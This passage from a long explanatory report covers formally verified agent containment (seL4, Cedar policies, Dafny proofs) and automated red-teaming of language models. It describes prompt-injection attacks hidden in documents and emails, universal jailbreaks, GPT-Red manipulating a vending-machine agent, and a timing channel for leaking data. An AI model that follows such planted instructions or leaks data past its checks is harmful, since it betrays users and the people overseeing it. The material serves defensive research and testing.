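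Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* also uses, does apply to individual programs. An agent could be programmed to work through every proof in a formal theory of arithmetic and leak a patient's record if it ever finds a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, the agent never leaks anything, but the theory cannot prove this because a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Some safe programs therefore have no safety proof in a given theory, although this example is contrived and a hospital would have no use for such an agent.

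Hasan (2026) makes a different argument in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

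Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and a policy together as a single string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any sound formal theory whose proofs a program can list, and for every sufficiently large *n*, the theory cannot prove a statement of the form

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

Suppose the theory could prove that some string *x* can be printed only by a program longer than *n* bits. A program could then search the theory's proofs for one of such a statement and print the *x* it names. Apart from the number *n*, this program has a fixed length, say 10,000 bits. If *n* is a million, writing it down adds only a few dozen bits. A program of just over 10,000 bits would then print a string that supposedly needs more than a million, which is a contradiction.

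The claim about complexity is the part that cannot be proved. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory cannot prove *K*(*x*) > *n* for large *n*, whether or not a policy is involved. Compliance may still be easy to prove. If a policy requires every letter to begin with "Dear", a letter that follows that word with a million random characters has very high complexity, but a program can confirm that it complies by reading the first four characters. Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and it is false for any policy that a program can check case by case.

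This error does not undermine Hasan's practical recommendation, which is to require each output to come with its own proof of compliance instead of looking for one verifier that recognises all acceptable behaviour. A gatekeeper that checks individual actions works in much the same way.

### What happened to the £59 million programme

ARIA backed Dalrymple's plan with £59 million, and work began in mid-2024. One part of the programme was to build tools for writing models and checking proofs, another was to use machine learning to train controllers that came with proofs, and a third was to apply the results. By April 2025, nine teams had funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's announcement, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

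In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part while it was selecting a team for the second phase. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the skills the programme needed. A dedicated research team therefore seemed much less valuable. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

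ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems but allowed existing projects to finish. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that these projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to provide AI than a general-purpose chat service. In planning them, ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption it now considers false. It has moved its applications work to cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

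Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools because of the pace of AI progress. Ammann also writes that the programme now aims to make society more resilient because an international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme had originally hoped for such an agreement if gatekeepers could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of its potential economic value in the meantime.

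Neither reason for the cancellation was a finding that world models don't work. The cancelled work would have tested whether a trained controller with a proof could outperform one without, and whether an organisation would use it, so ARIA has left the central claim of the original plan largely untested, even for bounded cases such as the grid. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools, as they mature, to energy, transport and medical devices.

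The thesis also lists questions the programme has not settled. How much AI agents can help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, although the programme's method doesn't require blind trust in them. Ammann is unsure whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Other open questions are how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity, who will maintain the open-source tools after the programme ends, and how companies can adopt verified products without weakening the evidence behind them. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to fund another round of applications that year.

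## Can the software around a model be proved secure?

Claim A in the hospital example is that the agent's process cannot send data outside the approved network. It concerns ordinary code: the operating system, the network gateway and the program that carries out the agent's requests. Every step this code can take is exactly defined, so a verifier can analyze it directly. Unlike claim D, claim A needs no mathematical model of patients or clinicians, and unlike claim C, it doesn't depend on how a language model responds to a hostile letter.

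### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a small kernel that leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel matches its specification.

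The specification describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how the kernel does it. A more detailed version adds the data structures and algorithms. The next level down is the C code, which the team translated into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step.

The team then proved that the code never does anything the specification rules out. The proof pairs each state of the running code with a state of the specification. Whenever the two match and the code takes a step, the specification allows a step after which they match again. They match when the kernel starts, so by induction they always match. Most of the work went into the more than 150 invariants the team needed, such as the condition that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type.

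The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof has 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Nobody has to read all 200,000 lines to trust the result, because Isabelle, the large program used to write the proof, can export a proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. That check would reveal mistakes made by Isabelle or by the people who wrote the proof.

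If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out crashes, infinite loops and buffer overflows in the kernel, even when the programs running on it are malicious. The proof covers malicious programs because it makes no assumptions about how programs behave. They may change any memory they have access to, in any way, at any time.

In 2009 the seL4 proof still relied on the C compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the boot code being correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reported that the verified part was 7,500 lines of C. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code, so it no longer relied on the compiler. It also proved that a program can read or change only what the kernel's permissions allow. These proofs apply to particular configurations of seL4 on particular chips.

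Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the specification may not describe what users expect. They argue that it is still easier to review than the code, because it is about a third as long and uses simpler concepts.

### Verified code on real vehicles

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this approach on vehicles including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that professional attackers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their source code and their documentation. They found serious vulnerabilities in all of the vehicles and took control of the quadcopter in flight.

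The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new version was free of memory errors and would drop any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The red team had another six weeks and found no way in.

The next test is more relevant to AI. The researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided the machine into two partitions. One held the verified code that communicated with the ground, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera application. This time the red team started with full administrator access to the Linux partition. They could destroy the camera application, but in six weeks they could not break out of the partition or disrupt the flight. Like the camera application, an AI agent would be an unverified component that an attacker may control.

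A failed attack is weak evidence by itself, but this one tested some of the assumptions that the proof relied on. It did not test the programme's assumptions that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access.

The assumptions behind a proof can fail. In 2011 Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated programs, found 325 bugs in C compilers. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. These were in a part that the proof did not cover and in CompCert's description of the hardware. After about six CPU-years of testing, Csmith had found no errors in CompCert's verified middle stages, although it found middle-stage errors in every other compiler it tested.

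### A rule that holds whatever the model outputs

Suppose that the hospital's agent can affect the world only by sending requests to a small program. The program stores a list *N* of approved destinations and the number *c* of the patient whose letter the agent is handling. Hospital staff set both. The program follows three rules:

- It allows a request to read patient *p*'s record only if *p* = *c*.
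- It allows a request to send text to destination *d* only if *d* is in *N*.
- It refuses every other request.

The claim to prove is that the program never sends text to a destination outside *N*. If a request asks to send text to a destination in *N*, the program sends it to that approved destination. For any other request, it sends nothing. So no single request can break the claim, and by induction no sequence of requests can. Because the proof covers every possible request, it holds whichever requests the model makes, even if the model is jailbroken or replaced by a more capable one.

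The reading rule also settles part of claim C. If the agent starts each letter with an empty memory and its training data contained no patient records, hostile text in the letter cannot make it disclose another patient's record, because it has never had access to one. This works only if staff decide which patient the letter concerns. If the program took *c* from the letter, an attacker could write in another patient's number.

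In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved rules of this kind for PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the AI model as a procedure that may return any action. Dafny confirmed that, whatever the model returns, the agent can read files only in its own workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. It then compiled the verified code into Python for use.

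The guarantee holds only if all the agent's actions must go through the verified code, so it does not cover an agent that can open a network connection some other way. A broad permission can also make the guarantee worthless. For example, if the approved tools include a command line that runs any program, the agent can do almost anything even though the proof is still valid.

### From the agenda to working systems

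Gekker and colleagues' July 2026 agenda proposes several properties to verify. One is a limit on how much data an agent can send out of a network, like the limit of *L* bytes in the gateway example. Another is isolation between agents that share machines, including a limit on how fast information can pass between them. Operators would also state which agents may communicate, and a verifier would confirm that the network settings enforce this. Verified logs would guarantee a complete and unaltered record of what agents did.

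Gekker and colleagues expect that there will be too many agents, acting too fast, for people to watch. They also warn against relying on one agent to review another, because models trained on similar data are likely to miss the same problems.

Access rules are the closest of these properties to routine use. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a policy service for agents generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway checks the agent's tool requests against rules written in a language called Cedar. It refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order.

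Cedar has no loops, so a program can translate a set of Cedar rules into a formula and check every possible request. This can expose a rule that permits everything by mistake, such as one for orders of "at least 100 items or fewer than 100". It can also show whether an edited rule allows requests that the old one blocked.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) explains that the proofs about Cedar cover a model of it written in Lean, not the program that makes the decisions. Cedar's developers wrote that program by hand in Rust, and they check that it agrees with the model by running both on random inputs. The paper's own method instead generates C code with a machine-checked proof that the code enforces the rules, but it supports a narrower range of rules.

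A rule may also depend on facts that the model supplies. In another AWS example, a discount requires a platinum customer and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the quantity. If it enters 50 for an order of 10, the rule is satisfied, and the discount tool has to catch the error.

To show that customers' virtual machines are isolated from each other, AWS has verified part of a hypervisor, the software that lets those machines share one computer. Its engineers announced the component in December 2025 in Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025), and InfoQ (2026) reported its general release on machines with AWS's Graviton5 chip in June 2026. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proofs show that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.

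Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs. These cover the core operations for managing virtual machines, but not yet the management of attached devices or all interrupt and fault handling. They assume that the compiler and hardware are correct. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Even a complete proof of the hypervisor would not establish claim A, because an agent can still misuse its own virtual machine's network connection.

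*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a prototype that isolates agents by running each agent and each tool in its own compartment on the seL4 kernel. An agent can call a tool only if it holds a capability, a permission that the kernel stores and no program can forge. The kernel also attaches a number to each call to identify the caller, so the log records which agent acted even if a hijacked agent claims to be another.

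The program that keeps this log has not been proved correct, so the log is not yet verified. The prototype also ran on emulated hardware with a debugging version of the seL4 kernel, which seL4's proofs do not cover.

Other researchers have applied proof to the code that passes data to and from a language model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for writing agents. The language tracks where each piece of data came from, so a tool can reject data from an untrusted source. Its security guarantees have machine-checked proofs in Lean.

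*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to check stated conditions before and after each action an agent takes. In a test on a controlled file system, these checks blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, short of the 95% target, and blocked no harmless ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The unsafe actions that got past the Lean checks did so because the conditions did not cover them, and the logs showed which conditions needed extending.

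### Cheaper proofs

Few software projects can devote 20 person-years to proof, but AI agents can now write very long proofs in days. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents used about six billion output tokens, by Anthropic's estimate. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform that coordinated the agents, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician already held a five-year grant to do the same work.

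The evidence on software comes from much smaller projects. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specification, the formal model and the proof for two agents built on PocketFlow. Each of the four runs used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to check each path through the code.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys similar work on ordinary code. One system, VeriStruct, verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules implementing standard data structures, such as linked lists and hash maps. Most of the results in the survey come from benchmark problems, so they don't show what an AI-written proof of a new kernel would cost. Gekker and colleagues expect AI to make verification practical for many more infrastructure components.

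### Stating what the code should do

No library contains an agreed statement of what a hospital's software should do, so someone has to write one before anyone can prove that the software meets it. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem did not have this problem, because the theorem has a short, agreed statement. A program confirmed that the agents' version matched the one already in Lean's main mathematical library.

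Even simple requests can be ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. Writing a formal specification requires choosing one of these results. A proof can then show that the code matches the specification, but only the user knows which result is right.

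Experts can miss errors in specifications too. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automatic test found the gap by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

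A similar gap got through the checks on one of Moon and Varshney's agents. The AI that wrote the specifications started from a template with fields for recording the agent's actions, but no field matched one of the things this agent did. When the AI could see the agent's code, it left the nearest field empty. The requirement that every recorded action be permitted was then true because there were no recorded actions. The specification passed all three automatic quality checks and Dafny accepted the proof, although nothing monitored the unmatched action. When the AI could not see the code, it used the nearest field as a substitute, so the requirement still applied to the action.

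AI-written access rules have the same weakness. AWS lets administrators describe a policy in ordinary language, and an AI model translates it into Cedar. *AutoCedar* (2026) and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) also combine AI-written rules with automatic checks. These checks can detect a rule that permits every refund. But if an administrator meant to limit refunds to $500 and typed $5,000, the rule is still consistent, and no analysis of the rule alone can find the mistake.

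Asking people about examples can help. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their results differ, and asks the user which results are right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The hospital's staff could answer similar questions, such as whether an agent handling a newborn's letter may read the mother's record. The rule *p* = *c* forbids this, which may not be what the staff want.

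### What the rules still allow

An agent can leak data without sending a forbidden message. It could send approved requests in quick succession to signal a 1 and pause to signal a 0, and anyone who can observe the timing could reconstruct a record bit by bit. The proofs for seL4 and PocketFlow do not cover timing. They also hold only if the hardware works. If a fault alters the stored list of approved destinations, the program will enforce the wrong list. The hospital would also need evidence, such as hardware attestation, that its provider is running the verified program.

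Alhindi's experiments show how much harm an agent can do with the permissions it needs for its work. They used 249 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads while it handles bank payments or workplace messages. An agent built on GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's instructions in 48% of runs when it had access to every tool, and in 7% when the kernel allowed only the tools each task required. When there was no attack, the restriction lowered the share of tasks completed from 68% to 58%, though this difference could be due to chance.

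GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and another might follow hostile instructions more or less often. Alhindi therefore also replaced the model with a script that attempted every call an attack needed. The kernel stopped 181 of 248 attacks, or 73%. This figure doesn't depend on how easily a model is fooled. However, Alhindi knew each task in advance and took the permitted tools from the benchmark's own solutions. An administrator who had to cover many possible tasks would probably permit more tools.

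All the attacks that succeeded under these limits used only permitted tools. With GPT-4o-mini, about half of them sent money to the attacker through the payment tool, which the agent needed to pay a bill. A rule limiting who can receive payments could stop some of these attacks, but someone would have to know the right recipients beforehand.

Harm can also come from a combination of agents that each have limited permissions. Alhindi built a team of five agents to process a company's invoices. Each agent lacked at least one of three abilities: reading outside emails, seeing private data and taking actions. But the agents passed text to one another, and an analysis of their permissions before the system started showed that an email could influence agents with access to private data and the power to act. In 7 of 40 test runs, a hostile email led the team to change a supplier's bank details.

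Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the emails with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The attack failed in all 40 runs. The hospital could use a similar program to extract a patient number from a referral letter, but its agent also has to read the clinical text to draft a reply, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text.

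## How does automated red-teaming find failures?

The software around the hospital's agent can limit which tools it uses, but the successful attacks in Alhindi's experiments misused tools the agent needed for its work. Whether a hostile letter can cause such misuse depends on the model. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will resist every hostile letter, so developers search for letters that succeed.

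Automated red-teaming searches for failures in a loop. It starts with a failure to look for, such as the disclosure of a patient's record. An attacker, usually another language model, proposes an input, and the target responds. A judge decides whether the response is a failure, and the attacker uses that verdict in its next attempt.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts for which the judge records a failure. Some researchers instead report the share of goals or scenarios with at least one successful attack, which gives a higher figure when the attacker has many tries.

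The judge can be a simple program when the failure is an action. For example, it can check whether money reached the attacker's account. When the failure is harmful text, the judge is usually another model, which makes mistakes.

### From generated questions to trained attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to test a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot's own underlying model generated half a million questions that might open a conversation. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language, then classified the chatbot's replies and flagged 18,444 of them, or 3.7%, as offensive.

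The attacker had no feedback in this first run. The team then tried several ways of adding it. One was reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker for each success, and it raised the share of offensive replies to more than 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the same word, because the attacker kept generating one kind of question that worked. The training already included a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Strengthening that penalty kept the questions more varied, but fewer of them succeeded.

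The way these attackers learn explains why they repeat themselves. A common method has the attacker write a group of candidates for each goal. A candidate's reward *r* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The program then compares each reward with the group's mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes candidates with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If two of eight candidates succeed, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so *A* is about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If both successes used the same approach, more of the next group will use it too, and after enough rounds almost every candidate will, which researchers call mode collapse. Another approach might work just as well, but the attacker gets no reward for it without trying it, and becomes less likely to try it with every round.

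Under this formula, the attacker learns nothing when all eight candidates succeed or all eight fail, because every reward then equals the mean. The attacker therefore needs a target that is neither too weak nor too strong.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier methods could produce varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. Their method, developed at OpenAI, first generates varied goals and then trains an attacker with rewards for both success and variety.

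### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attacker, which OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model took.

Under its stated threat model, GPT-Red may change a small number of unprotected files or one piece of outside material that the target will read, such as a search result or an email. It may not change the user's request. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks these rules and give it no reward. Without these checks, GPT-Red could be rewarded for altering things that a real outsider could not reach.

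Within one task, GPT-Red can draft an attack, try it on the target, read the response and revise the draft, but only the final version counts. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, revising after each try succeeded more often than making the same number of independent tries.

The targets train at the same time as GPT-Red, in a setup called self-play. GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it cannot do well by refusing everything. Once the targets learn to resist one kind of attack, that kind succeeds less often, and GPT-Red has to find another.

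Self-play alone did not prevent mode collapse. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that using varied targets encouraged the attacker to look for each target's particular weaknesses. When they trained an early version of the attacker against nine targets, the attacks it found against one did not always work on the other eight.

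OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers by recreating the scenarios of a public prompt-injection competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human attackers in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-5.5 without special training roughly matched the human attackers when it had one attempt, and did much better when it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

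GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item costing more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red placed directly in the chat succeeded against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is weak evidence about the hospital, where the attack would arrive in a document. In a rerun of the competition scenarios, which hide attacks in outside material, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time.

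GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so attacks and tasks kept out of its training are a harder test. It resisted attacks in these harder tests between just over 50% and 89% of the time, although scoring errors sometimes made a score of 100% impossible.

Even at a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent.

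### An attacker for new goals

Most trained attackers learn from a judge built for a fixed set of harms, often offensive or dangerous text. A company may want to test for other failures, such as recommending software packages that don't exist. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA built an attacker that accepts any goal written in ordinary language (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, 2026).

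A large model first turns the goal into specific examples, suggested approaches and a scoring guide. The attacker, a model with only 8 billion parameters, writes attacks based on the examples and approaches. During training, a judge model uses the guide to score the target's responses, so nobody has to build a dedicated judge beforehand.

The attacker's success rate rose from 33.89% to 85% on the goals used in training, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on new goals. Another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on the new goals. Padmakumar and colleagues used a model to score the training goals and fixed detection programs to score the new ones, so the gap between 85% and 29.35% may partly reflect the difference in scoring.

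On some new goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero. The large model had changed these goals so much while expanding them that the detector was not checking for what the attacker was trying to do. Reporting only the zero scores would have made the target look safe.

Training didn't make the attacks more varied. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but some training runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

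### Why variety matters

Let *R*ₜ be the share of scenarios in which a target withstands a determined attacker who is limited to technique *t*. An attacker who can use any technique needs only one that works, so the target's robustness can be no higher than the lowest *R*ₜ. A red team that tries only some techniques may miss that lowest value and overstate the target's robustness.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular family of techniques, the model resisted in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same family but did not explore it thoroughly enough to find the additional failures.

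Damianakis and Psounis measure variety by coverage, the share of 34 catalogued prompt-injection techniques with which an attacker succeeds at least once. They ran two versions of their own attacker, AutoPI, against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. One version kept improving a known attack, while the other worked through the catalogue and revised the attacks that failed.

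| Search | Scenarios with a success | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a known attack | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| Work through the catalogue | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The first search looks better on success rate alone, but it missed 11 techniques that worked in the second. It had also stopped finding new techniques by attempt 100. Three other recent attackers succeeded with at most 22 techniques.

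Coverage is a limited measure. Damianakis and Psounis wrote the catalogue themselves, and coverage doesn't count attacks that are missing from it. A language model also assigned the technique labels. High coverage against one model may not carry over to another. The catalogue search succeeded in only 6 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target in the study.

### Training on near-duplicates

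Developers use successful attacks to train the next model, so a narrow red team can also produce a narrow defence. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), in which He, Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on standard attacks and added new ones from RL-Hammer, an attacker that learns by reinforcement learning. The new attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the success rate of an attack family that the model had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

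In the same experiment, the training lowered the average success rate from 33.3% to 19.6% for unseen fixed attacks and from 57.5% to 40.0% for an attacker that revised its attempts. The training therefore helped overall, but it made the model more vulnerable to one family of attacks. It also made the model less useful, reducing the share of tasks it completed with no attack present from 61.9% to 49.5%.

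This experiment cannot show that the repetition caused the rise, because it had no comparison model trained on an equal number of varied attacks. He and colleagues tested variety more directly by running RL-Hammer with and without a reward for new strategies. They divided each run into phases and trained a fresh model on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, the success rate of another unseen attack family rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. Most of that fall reflects the high rate in the first phase, and the two runs ended only five points apart.

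*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. He, Wang and colleagues trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unseen attacks. In their worst results, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

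The difference of eight tasks out of 40 is small and could be due to chance, and the team had chosen these tasks because they were easy to attack. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the team's four set-ups. Both attackers had safeguards against repetition, but these measured differences in wording, and an attacker can reword the same attack thousands of times.

PIPETTE, the team's own system, compares attacks by how they work. A language model describes the strategy behind each successful attack, and a program finds a small set of components that combine to reproduce most of the descriptions. The attacker earns an extra reward for a successful attack that the known components don't explain. Zorz reports that standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. An attacker that could revise its attempts about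 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The protected Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%.

### How long it takes to break safeguards

Some red teams measure how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tries to get past the safeguards that stop models from helping with serious crimes. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests in one area.

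In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but finding them was becoming harder. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse increased about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours.

Several hours of expert work may deter a casual attacker, but it is a small obstacle for an organised group. The time needed also depends on the testers' skill and tools, and an attacker like GPT-Red could shorten it. Because the comparison covers only two models, it doesn't show that safeguards are improving everywhere.

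### Attacks on the systems around a model

The same loop can test a computer network. The attacker is an agent that runs commands instead of writing prompts, and its goal might be to take control of the network's main server. The network's responses provide the feedback, and a program can check whether the agent has reached the goal.

The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks for this purpose. In December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised a hardened network without help in every run they completed. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended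 network until April.

The result shows that a network with no planted weaknesses can still be open to an attack that costs less than hiring a consultant for an hour. It doesn't show that the models could break into a well-monitored company, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

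*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an October 2026 case in which Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, said that its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws.

The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Post's coverage, sets out both sides. Cathedral said it had reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages about advanced models. It also said that the defences of important American technology fall seriously short of what attackers can now do, and called the findings a warning to US companies.

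Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contact details and basic account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the models' weights or its AI systems' code. According to Anthropic, its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access that day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the third-party tools. This is compatible with the 12-hour figure if Cathedral started counting when it turned to those tools.

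Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and minimised its access to data. Both companies have an interest in how people see the episode, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic has to reassure its customers. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and concluded that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although many companies have the same difficulty.

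The two sides agree that the agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic had connected to its systems. A proof about Anthropic's own code would not have covered that route.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

A successful search makes a system safer only if someone fixes what it finds. OpenAI could add GPT-Red's attacks to the training of its next model. Flaws in widely used software are harder to fix, because the people who find them usually don't control the code.

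Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so only about 4% of the total was marked as fixed. VulnCheck's review criticized the project. The true share may be higher if the ledger does not yet record some repairs.

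AI agents can search many programs at once, but a maintainer has to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Users then have to install the new version. Until they do, any attacker whose own agents find the flaw can exploit it.

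## What does it prove when a red team finds nothing?

Suppose the hospital's provider fixes every flaw its red team has found, runs the search again and finds nothing. One confirmed disclosure would have refuted claim C, that hostile text in a document will not make the agent disclose records. A clean run doesn't prove claim C, but it puts an upper bound on how often the agent fails on attempts like those in the test.

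### The rule of three

Suppose that the agent fails on each attempt with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it withstands all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

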